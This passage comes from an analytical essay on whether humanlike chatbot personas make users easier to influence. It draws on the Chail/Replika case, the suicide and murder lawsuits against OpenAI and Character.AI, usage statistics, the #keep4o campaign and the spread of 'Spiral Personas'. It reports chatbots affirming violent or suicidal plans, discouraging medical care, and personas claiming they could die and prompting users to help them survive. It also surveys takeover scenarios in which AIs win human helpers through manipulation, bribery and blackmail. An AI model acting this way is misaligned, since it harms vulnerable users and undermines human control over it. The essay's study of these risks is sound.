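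But on 11 December, when Chail said that he would probably die, Sarai answered that she wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. So the persona seems to have strengthened Chail's intention and then helped to end it. This fits the premise that an attached user is open to influence whatever its purpose, although the evidence is mostly Chail's own account, given two months later in a psychiatric hospital.

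Two of the three psychiatrists in the case commented on the effect of Sarai's encouragement. One thought that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to it. The other, instructed by the prosecution, thought that the chatbot's support may have reinforced his intentions, but that he still knew he was talking to an AI. Hilliard did not rule on whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

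It is also unclear how much of Sarai came from Replika. Chail had seen or heard four imagined figures since childhood, three men and a woman, and he came to believe that the woman and the chatbot were the same person. The three men disappeared within weeks of his arrest, but Sarai remained until he began taking antipsychotic medication. Without the app, he might still have heard a woman's voice that approved of his plan.

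Of the chatbot's effects on him, his hope of being with Sarai after death depends most clearly on the persona. He told a psychiatrist that this hope was quite a big motivating factor, and on Christmas Eve the chatbot agreed that they would be united in death. A plain assistant could hardly have given him that reason to carry out his plan, though it could have praised the plan.

### Claims against Character.AI and OpenAI

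The other six cases are civil lawsuits, and most of what the public knows about them comes from one side.

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Business Standard reports that she claimed an emotionally intimate relationship with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character had played a part in his death. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court will decide whether her claim was right.

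Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and given him instructions. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company denies that ChatGPT caused the death and blames Adam's misuse of it, because its terms forbid users from asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer called the reply disturbing and said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

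Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate and hers have both sued OpenAI. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy, that people he knew were trying to kill him, and that his love had brought the program to life and given it a soul. In April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue, rejecting OpenAI's argument that they were an improper attempt to use two courts at once. He reasoned partly that ChatGPT might have contributed to one death and not the other, but he did not decide whether it contributed to either.

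Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) relays his parents' account. They say he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework and hobbies, and began asking it about Stoic philosophy in January. They allege that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death, although it had his age.

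Two recent suits involve medical advice. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer who had died in February from complications of epilepsy, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her to cut down her epilepsy medication, hide this from her doctors and dismiss worrying symptoms. Business Standard reports that OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeing a doctor before he suffered a life-threatening blood clot. OpenAI says ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care.

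### What the persona seems to have done

The table sorts the cases by what the chatbot did or, in the lawsuits, allegedly did.

| Behaviour | Cases | Could a plain assistant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming a plan or belief | Chail, Raine, Soelberg, Habib, Wan | Yes |
| Turning the person away from others | Soelberg (friends and mother), Wan and Winters (doctors) | Yes, at least with doctors |
| Offering love or intimacy | Chail, Setzer, Soelberg | No |
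| Encouraging a particular action | Chail, Raine, Wan | Yes |

Affirmation is the most common behaviour, and a chatbot can do it without a persona. The reported allegations about Wan include nothing about love or friendship. If they are true, an assistant that only sounded helpful and confident influenced a decision that led to her death. This is roughly what the sceptic would expect. The case also resembles the savings example, since Wan had to rely on advice she may not have been able to check.

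A persona could still change how affirmation affects someone. Chail asked Sarai whether he was still a good person and whether she still loved him, rather than whether his plan was sound, and people only ask such questions of someone whose opinion of them matters. The experiments on sycophancy found that a neutral tone had much the same effect as a friendly one, but they did not test this possibility because their participants had no relationship with the model.

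A user can also become isolated without any effort by the chatbot. Chail wrote that he had lied to almost everyone except Sarai. A friend who heard the same things might have called the police, so an AI confidant can do harm by taking the place of a person who would have intervened. A plain assistant could do the same, but a user is presumably more likely to confide in a character who claims to love him. Raine's case is less clear because, if OpenAI's account is correct, he had also turned to people and got no help.

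The offer of love is the only behaviour in the table that a plain assistant can't imitate. On 18 December Chail asked Sarai how much of her love was a lie, and she answered that she was "a robot through and through". The next day she told him that their love was real. Hilliard saw merit in one psychiatrist's view that Chail was testing reality with such questions but didn't accept the results. An artificial companion can apparently keep influencing someone who has just been reminded that it is artificial, at least if he is losing touch with reality.

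### Designed companions and general assistants

Chail's relationship with Sarai became intimate almost immediately. After three days he was asking about her love, and after a week Sarai suggested romantic role play. Relationships with ChatGPT took much longer to become that intimate, if they ever did. Raine first used it for schoolwork, and Habib first asked it about cameras and hiking routes. Soelberg's estate blames the deaths on his "relationship" with ChatGPT, and puts the word in quotation marks.

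Ibrahim and colleagues found that one humanlike reply makes another more likely. A user who treats a general assistant as a confidant for several months may therefore get more and more replies that suit the role, and the assistant may acquire a persona that nobody designed.

These cases may also involve so much conversation because safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations, and it lists long conversations among the areas where it is strengthening its safeguards. If safeguards do weaken this way, a chatbot will produce more harmful replies to its heaviest users whether or not they are attached to it. The harm would then depend on the length of the conversation, and the attachment might be a side effect.

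Five of the seven cases involve ChatGPT and two involve chatbots designed as companions. ChatGPT has far more users, so these counts don't show that companions are safer. A fair comparison would need the number of serious incidents per user, among people who were equally lonely or ill when they started using the chatbots.

### What a case cannot show

None of these cases gives a value for A, because nobody knows what the same person would have done otherwise. Wan might have cut her medication after reading an internet forum instead, and Chail had already bought a weapon. Sarai's messages show that a companion can affirm a plan to kill, but not that this made the attempt more likely.

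A second difficulty is that someone who is becoming psychotic or suicidal may both turn to a chatbot and come to harm because of the illness, so chatbot use and harm will occur together even if the chatbot has no effect. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas and may have been psychotic as early as September, well before he met Sarai. According to the complaint on behalf of Soelberg's estate, Soelberg had struggled with alcohol.

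An earlier illness doesn't rule out the chatbot's influence. The psychiatrist thought that Chail was particularly vulnerable to encouragement, which would mean that his illness increased the persona's effect. The effect of such personas would then be concentrated in a few people. Habib's parents say that their son had no history of mental health problems and that the police found none either. If they are right, a persona can sometimes have this effect on someone who isn't ill. But teenagers can hide suicidal thoughts from their families, and the lack of any record is weak evidence that he was well.

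The public also sees only a selection of cases. Relatives sue when someone has died and left a transcript that a lawyer considers strong. Cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide don't lead to lawsuits, and Sarai's remark about living is known only because Chail was on trial for something else. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three suits against OpenAI in one press release that opens with a quotation from Habib's father. This is an ordinary way to publicise a lawsuit, but it makes the most distressing cases the best known.

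More complaints also don't necessarily mean more evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on one day in October 2026, in the same week as five private plaintiffs. The states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight complaints should count as little more evidence of how ChatGPT affects people than one would.

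Both sides also choose what to quote. OpenAI says the Raine family's complaint quotes selected parts of the chat logs without their context. OpenAI has chosen its own extracts too, including the one about suicidal thoughts at 11, and outsiders can't check either version because the logs are sealed. In Chail's case, Durbin, Mackintosh and White (2023) report that he exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, under a heading about how she encouraged him. Quoting only her statement that his plan was wise would leave out that he credited her with stopping it.

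### How common attachment and crisis are

Case reports don't include the number of people who used the same systems without coming to harm, so they can't be used to calculate how common harm is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best available estimates for ChatGPT. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million people, the approximate number of weekly ChatGPT users in 2025.

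| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied number of people a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The categories overlap, so the numbers can't be added up. The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs, which the user figure leaves out. OpenAI warns that detecting something so rare means tolerating some false alarms. If only 0.05% of users were actually attached to this degree, and the detector found them all but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, the measured rate would be 0.15%, and two out of three flagged users would be false alarms. The true figures could also be higher, since some people hide what they feel.

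These numbers show how little one can infer from the number of known deaths. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users did so at the same rate, there would be

800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000

deaths a year among them even if the chatbot had no effect at all. Many of these people would have talked to it in their last weeks, and some would have told it about their plans. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore compatible with no effect. They are equally compatible with a serious one. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 720 extra deaths a year, and nobody could detect them by collecting cases. A chatbot that prevented 720 deaths would be just as hard to notice.

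### Attachment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between attachment and influence in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a user "disempowered" if a conversation makes the user's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act in ways that don't fit their values. The researchers couldn't observe this directly, so they had a version of Claude rate each relevant conversation for its potential to disempower the user.

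About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Claude might, for example, confirm a user's belief that the government was plotting against them. This potential most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely from outright invention. Anthropic puts severe attachment at about 1 conversation in 1,200 and severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, at about 1 in 300. These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counts users and messages.

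Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that a user had apparently adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in about 1 conversation in 2,100, and that a user had followed Claude's advice and regretted it in about 1 in 5,600. Most of the regrets were about messages Claude had drafted to partners, former partners or relatives.

Attachment was one of four "amplifying factors" in the study, along with vulnerability, dependence and "authority projection" (treating the AI as an authority over one's own judgement). Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when each factor was more severe. The association was strongest for attachment and authority projection. This is probably the most direct evidence from everyday use that attached people are easier to influence.

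This is still only a correlation, and the method may exaggerate it. The researchers could count a harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who is attached to Claude is more likely to come back and report that they sent the message or left their partner, while someone who uses it as a tool may do the same thing and never mention it. One model rated both attachment and harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could score highly on both.

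The checks on the ratings are not very demanding either. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the human had chosen "severe".

The vast majority of the attachment was to Claude itself, and a smaller share was to characters users had created. This gives sceptics some evidence that strong attachment doesn't need an elaborate persona like Mia. It doesn't show that people would become as attached to an assistant with no name or warmth, because Claude has a name and a fairly warm manner. The finding also comes from a general assistant, and people who want an invented partner may use a companion app instead. Attached users most often gave Claude the role of substitute therapist, and romantic partner was also common. A fluent assistant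 can listen well, which is a large part of a therapist's job, without claiming to feel anything.

In cases of authority projection, users most often cast Claude as an expert or mentor, and their deference was associated with harm about as strongly as attachment was. Like the courier robot, a chatbot that people regard as an expert may be able to influence them without their affection.

### Harm without a hostile goal

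Nobody has shown that any of the systems in these cases had a goal hostile to its user, and Sarai's messages don't fit one. She approved of an assassination in which Chail expected to die, but told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve she said both that she would never let him die and that they would be united in death. A system working towards an outcome would have been more consistent. These replies look more like those of a model that gives a loving answer to each message without regard to what came before.

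Anthropic similarly reports that users in its own data asked Claude what to do or whether they were right, and Claude obliged, so they were not passive victims of manipulation. The closest the lawsuits come to alleging a hostile goal is the claim by Soelberg's estate that OpenAI put profit ahead of its users' safety. That would mean the company tolerated the harm, but not that it wanted it.

One could conclude that these cases show only the low end of the harm a persona can do, and that a hostile system would do much worse. If a companion can encourage a killing by accident, a hostile one could do so in every message, leave out the remark about living, and look for the people most likely to act.

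But accidental harm may be easier to cause than deliberate harm. Chail had already made his plan, and in Anthropic's data the chatbot mostly strengthened beliefs users already held. A hostile system would usually need people to do something they did not want to do, and agreeing with them would not help. For example, the woman with the savings may have no interest in the fund until Mia mentions it.

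In two of the cases, the chatbot may have moved the user in a new direction. Habib's parents allege that ChatGPT led their son from Marcus Aurelius to nihilism, but he may have led the conversation there himself through his questions. Chail said that Sarai's words turned him against a plan he had prepared for most of a year. This change of mind probably saved his life, and it is the strongest example here of a persona moving someone against his intentions.

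Hostile influence may also be hard for its target to recognise. Users who regretted acting on Claude's advice tended to rate those conversations poorly, but Sharma and colleagues found that users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. An attached user can feel betrayed only after noticing that something is wrong, and these users apparently hadn't noticed.

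## Users who have campaigned or acted on behalf of an AI

An AI that wanted human helpers would need to get people to act, not just change their opinions. Helpers might have to do more than move their own money. They might have to argue with strangers, put pressure on a company or spend months on a project that benefits the AI. People have already done such things for chatbots, though nobody has shown that any AI planned it. The two best-documented examples are the campaign to save OpenAI's GPT-4o and a collection of Reddit users who posted on behalf of their chatbots.

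### The campaign to save GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says this took less than 24 hours, while Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé sur les réseaux* (2026) says five days. One may be counting to OpenAI's promise to restore the model and the other to its return.

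On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model earlier because some paying users needed more time to adapt their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It added that newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

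Clubic converts the 0.1% into 800,000 people by applying it to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day, so the real number was probably lower. But free users had lost access to GPT-4o in August, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. If OpenAI counted them in its percentage, more than 0.1% of the people who could still choose GPT-4o were using it.

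The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One long-standing supporter had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that others could run it. Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

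### A companion or a useful tool

People also protest when a company withdraws a product that has no personality, so the campaign is evidence about personas only to the extent that supporters were attached to a character.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it as a tool, including 6% that did both. Together, these made up 501 posts. Most posts fitted none of Lai's categories, and all 1,482 came from 381 accounts, so a few devoted people could have shaped the result.

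Some users could not have accepted any replacement for GPT-4o. One, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others had built their work around the model's habits and saw its removal as harmful to their business. But one of these users also called the model a "partner", and personal and practical attachment are often hard to separate.

Wu's larger study has the same difficulty. It covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its manner or the quality of its replies, and 54% mentioned at least one of the two. The share of posts whose reasons involved something like a persona is therefore 37% or 54%, depending on whether liking the way a model writes counts as attachment to a character.

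Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts. A human re-sorted 200 of them by users' reasons and agreed moderately well with a panel of models, but Wu has not yet checked the sorting of users' demands in the same way.

A better test would replace the model with one of equal quality but a different character. The switch to GPT-5 did not do this, because many users thought the new model was less creative as well as colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes in its title that the model became less empathetic, and treats the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable.

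*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people with AI companions through 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found changes to the model more disruptive than pressure from friends or public opinion. Some responded by instructing the new model how to behave, or by moving their companion to another company's chatbot. People who succeed at this have less reason to campaign, so posts under the hashtag probably over-represent people whom no substitute would satisfy.

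Anger at losing a choice also drove part of the protest. In Lai's data, 52% of the posts that used words such as "forced" demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of other posts. The posts with such words were no more likely than the others to express grief or betrayal. Only 31 posts used such words, but the pattern suggests that OpenAI would have faced some protest even if GPT-4o had been a plain assistant.

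### Lopez's collection

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes people who did far more for a chatbot than sign a petition. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to see what AIs were persuading people to do. In replies to readers, she said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands in all.

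In a typical case, starting around April 2025, a user announced that their chatbot had "awakened". The user then posted long texts that the chatbot had mostly written, and gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests. Lopez calls these chatbot characters "Spiral Personas" because they shared a mystical fascination with spirals. Nearly all seemed to have started on GPT-4o.

Many users went on to work on the persona's behalf. They spread "seeds", which are prompts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which are files that let a particular character continue on another model. They also ran forums and websites, campaigned for AI rights, and published manifestos, some explicitly meant to end up in future models' training data. Some copied messages back and forth between two chatbots. In one exchange the chatbots switched to a simple code,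 so the users passing them on probably no longer understood the messages.

In CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), Lopez estimates that about 30% of cases involved a project of this kind. That would be about 35 people in her 115 recorded cases. She puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so even 10,000 cases would be about one user in 19,000.

Lopez looked in places where people post about awakened AIs, so her cases are people who were already acting publicly for a chatbot. They can't be used to estimate how often attachment leads to such behaviour. She also found few full transcripts, so it is usually unclear whether the user or the chatbot first suggested a project. In the transcripts she did find, the user had often begun with a seed copied from someone else, and so presumably wanted an awakened AI from the start.

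Lopez considers whether the personas are friends, parasites or enemies. She thinks it most likely that most are parasites, which spread through users and harm them, but without malice or a plan. One commenter explained how this could happen. A paragraph of text is enough to make another model continue a persona. If one type of persona encourages its user to post about it, that type will reach more chatbots than the others. Over time, the most common personas would be those best at getting people to spread them, even though no model intended it.

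Other readers doubted that the personas were in charge. One argued that the impulse came from the humans and that the chatbot only amplified it. Lopez's main evidence against this is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, and some were upset to find that others had the same "insights". But nearly all of them had talked to the same model, and many had read the same forums, so the themes could have converged even if the users chose their projects themselves. *Persona Parasitology* fairly points out that the talk of parasites has been mostly descriptive, and asks what predictions follow from it.

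Lopez was surprised to find that using AI for romantic or sexual role play did not seem to make a case more likely, though many of the relationships became romantic later. Drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were stronger predictors. The persona was still essential to the work users did for the AI. They wrote files to help it survive only because it had claimed that it could die, which a plain assistant does not do.

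The users' commitment was also fragile. About half of the accounts Lopez followed stopped posting about spirals after August 2025. She attributes this to the withdrawal of GPT-4o, but OpenAI restored the model to paying customers within days, and some people may have lost interest. One user believed for six months that a ChatGPT persona might be conscious, but gave up the belief after a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the persona's claims.

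### AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, warned of a much larger version of this in his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (August 2025). He argued that developers could soon build an AI that seems conscious by combining fluent language, memory, an empathetic personality and claims of inner experience. He expected many people to believe it was conscious and to campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship. In *Illusions of AI consciousness* (*Science*, 2025), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino warned that if society gave AI systems a right to continue existing, it could lose the ability to shut down a dangerous one. Both arguments apply even if the AI is not conscious and is not trying to win anyone over.

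The GPT-4o campaign gives these arguments modest support. Of the posts that contained a demand, only 12% included one for rights, welfare or ethical treatment, and Wu's category covers users' rights as well as AI's. Far more included demands that OpenAI explain itself (46%) or keep GPT-4o available (42%). In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking AI slightly strengthened people's belief in AI consciousness, so the share of users calling for AI rights could grow as such systems spread.

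Some advocates would reply that they made a moral judgement and were not manipulated. One of Lopez's readers compared their behaviour to humanitarian aid. Someone who believes a conscious being is in danger has good reason to post strange texts on Reddit if that might help, and if the belief is false, this is misguided altruism. Lopez is more comfortable with AI-rights advocacy than with any of the other projects, because it is mostly open and honest. She adds that even a tiny chance that such personas are persons could matter morally, given how many conversations take place.

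I think this reply is right about many advocates' motives, but it doesn't remove the concern about control. A person can be sincere and still have formed a belief because a chatbot said it was suffering. Lopez also thinks many users acted partly because their persona had made them feel important. Sincere campaigners would obstruct the shutdown of a dangerous system as much as deceived ones would. But if companies dismissed all such advocacy as manipulation, an AI that really could suffer would have no way of getting help.

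One way to tell whether someone defends an AI out of principle or attachment is to see whether they defend other AIs too. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o. Someone who thinks it is wrong to retire a possibly conscious model should object to those retirements too. A person who objects only to GPT-4o's retirement may still be sincere, but their moral view probably depends on the persona.

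### What the helpers gave up and achieved

Most of the campaign's supporters risked little. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, and others threatened to cancel their subscriptions. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, citing a Wired report, describes fans in China who use special software to reach ChatGPT because it is blocked there. Some of them wrote to Microsoft and SoftBank, two of OpenAI's investors. The most committed supporters posted for months, and the accounts in Wu's data averaged about ten posts each. The users Lopez describes gave more of their time, and some lost touch with reality.

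GPT-4o also made it easier for users to campaign for it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that many of the messages asking him to bring the model back were "clearly written by 4o". People use ChatGPT to write all kinds of messages, and an assistant without a humanlike persona would draft a complaint just as readily, so this doesn't show that the model wanted to survive. Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had found such a successful tactic by luck, but later became less sure. Transcripts showing whether users or the model first suggested the messages would help settle this.

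OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o within days of a protest in August 2025, but went ahead with the final retirement in February 2026, when the number of protest posts was highest. It had many more customers to lose in August, including people who only wanted to finish their work, because GPT-4o had been the default model until the day it disappeared. Attached users were therefore most effective when ordinary customers wanted the same thing.

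Even so, they helped keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more ways to customise ChatGPT's responses. If this made the newer models warmer, users may be more likely to become attached to them too.

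## Human allies in accounts of how a misaligned AI could gain power

The people who campaigned to save GPT-4o were helping an AI, but as far as anyone knows, no AI planned their campaign. In accounts of how a misaligned AI could take power from humanity, people often help carry out the AI's plan. They let the AI out of confinement, rent servers for it, do its laboratory work or give it more authority. A humanlike persona would make a takeover more likely only if it made some of these people easier to win over.

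The accounts are thought experiments and stories, so they can't show that an AI would try to take over or that it would succeed. According to a review in Lawfare, the most recent one leaves open whether an AI would succeed. But the accounts show where an AI might depend on people.

### What each account needs people for

The oldest account is the AI-box argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky turned into a game in 2002. One player is an AI confined to a text channel, and the other is a gatekeeper who can release it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an AI far more capable than humans, whose skills include manipulating people. In his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat them by outnumbering them. *AI 2027* (2025) tells the story of a takeover month by month. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares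 tell another takeover story, about an AI called Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

| Account | What people do for the AI | When | How the AI wins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-box argument | Release it | At the start | Conversation alone |
| Bostrom | Release it, and carry out physical tasks | At the start, and while it prepares in secret | Manipulation, payment, blackmail or a false story |
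| Karnofsky | Rent servers and property | Before any open conflict | Manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises |
| *AI 2027* | Grant it autonomy, then build its factories | Until robots can replace them | Good advice, selective evidence, favours, high wages, perhaps blackmail |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Supply money, a public face and access to laboratories | For some months after its escape | Friendship, bribes, scams and deception |

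Only the story of Sable lists friendship as a separate method, although "manipulation" could include it. Ideology plays the smallest part and appears mainly in the same story, where members of an AI cult help a virus escape from a laboratory.

### Gatekeepers and officials

In the first two AI-box games, Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to talk a volunteer into releasing him. The players typed to each other for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky owed the gatekeeper $10 or $20 if he failed. He won both games and later won one of three more played for higher stakes.

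His rules exclude most of the methods in the other accounts. The AI's player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a dangerous blueprint doesn't count as a win, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly. The player can only use conversation, and two hours of it might produce rapport but is unlikely to produce attachment.

The players also keep their conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument, to sympathy for an imaginary prisoner or to something else. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* reports on later games and proposes different rules, but a few more games between enthusiasts are still anecdotal evidence. At most, the wins show that some people will give in during a typed conversation, without a long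 friendship beforehand.

The idea of keeping an AI in a box, cut off from the internet, now looks dated. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that people used to say nobody would be stupid enough to give an AI internet access, and calls that claim laughable today. An AI that is already connected still needs permission to do more, and the people who can grant it are the gatekeepers.

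In *AI 2027*, the people who help the AI gain power sit on a committee that oversees a fictional company, OpenBrain. After a whistleblower leaks evidence that the company's AI is misaligned, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. The AI then designs a successor, Agent-5, which gains more autonomy by producing evidence that encourages the committee to trust it and making sure that no contrary evidence appears. The committee already believes that things are fine, and a Chinese rival is only a few months behind, so the members don't have to like Agent-5 to give it more autonomy.

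In the next stage, Agent-5 has a persona that senior officials talk to by video, with charismatic avatars that are better company than any human. Most users spend hours a day with it, and losing access would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Agent-5 influences officials by subtly slanting its advice and trading political favours, and it might blackmail an especially stubborn one.

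But *AI 2027* says in a note on persuasion that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the charisma and political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, the story doesn't need the avatars, since a plain assistant that gave the best advice in Washington would presumably become a trusted adviser too.

The persona might matter more when someone proposes to switch Agent-5 off. Officials would miss its help with their work whatever its character, but they would feel they were losing a friend only if it had a persona. In the story, even people who suspect Agent-5 often soften after long conversations because it is so lovable and wise. A plain assistant could also be wise, but lovableness is harder to separate from a persona. So friendship may help an AI keep its powers more than it helps it gain new ones.

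In the scenario, one American in ten also considers an AI "a close friend" by July 2027, but these people never help with the takeover. The AI needs a small number of officials, and it reaches them through their work.

### Servers, money and laboratories

In Karnofsky's scenario, hundreds of millions of AIs work for companies and secretly want to take over. If people found out, they could shut down the places where most of the servers are, so the AIs need a "headquarters" where they can run servers and build equipment. A human ally could rent it. Since it would officially be human property, the authorities would have difficulty noticing anything wrong.

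A humanlike persona adds little to most ways of gaining a human ally. Someone can rent out a server for a good fee without liking the customer, and blackmail doesn't depend on the victim liking the blackmailer. Deception requires a believable cover story, but a job title or company name can provide one.

In Karnofsky's sincere promise, by contrast, the AIs might tell people that they will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. To accept this, a helper has to believe that the AIs will keep their word once they no longer need help. The woman with the savings might believe it of Mia after a year of talking to her in the evenings, but not of a system she had never spoken to. However, a plain assistant that had kept many small agreements could also cite that record as evidence.

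Bostrom's book includes an example from Yudkowsky in which an AI designs proteins and orders the matching DNA by post. It then needs one person to mix the contents of some vials. The AI might pay, blackmail or deceive that person. Friendship could also work, but spending a few weeks befriending someone would be slow for a task that takes an afternoon.

Sable uses more methods than any of the others. According to SuperSummary, it steals a copy of itself and gets 2,000 specialised chips through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity, so it sets up its first base without having to befriend anyone. Over the next two months, copies of a smaller version befriend isolated people, run social media accounts through human proxies and cheat vulnerable people. They also earn wages as remote freelancers, using generated video in job interviews. Sable also bribes researchers,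 supplies tools to criminals and has a human intermediary install robots in a remote barn.

Friendship is therefore one of about a dozen methods, and it isn't clear from the story which of them Sable could have done without. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website that they wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have, and they describe the plot as one arbitrary route among many to the same end. If they are right, removing humanlike personas would still leave an AI like Sable with other ways to gain power. It could still help against a weaker system with fewer options.

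### Why people become spies

Intelligence services persuade people to take serious risks in secret, so their recruits are a closer comparison for an AI's helpers than people who rate their opinions in a survey. Officers traditionally sum up spies' motives as MICE (money, ideology, compromise and ego), where compromise means blackmail or other pressure, and friendship isn't included. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, argues that MICE is too simple and recommends Cialdini's six principles of influence instead. Liking is one of the six, along with reciprocity, authority, scarcity, consistency and the example of other people.

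Rapport matters most before recruitment. An intelligence officer often spends months getting to know a possible recruit, partly to learn which motive might work and partly so that the person will listen to the request instead of reporting it. Some services have relied on affection more directly. East Germany sent men to court secretaries in West German government offices, and some of the women passed on secrets for years.

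But many known spies had a motive to spy before they had a handler. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, found that two-thirds of the American spies who had begun since 1990 were volunteers, though she could study only spies whom the authorities had identified, and carefully handled recruits may be harder to catch than volunteers. *AI 2027* also includes a spy at OpenBrain who passes secrets to China, and suggests that the reason could be blackmail, sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, or a mistaken belief about who is receiving the secrets.

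An AI could use rapport in the same supporting role with far less labor. A chatbot can be friendly to all its users at once, while a human officer can cultivate only a few people at a time, and the scam compound described earlier used most of its staff to find and befriend victims. A hostile system would therefore probably use friendship even if it added very little, so finding that a system had befriended its helpers would not prove that they helped because of the friendship.

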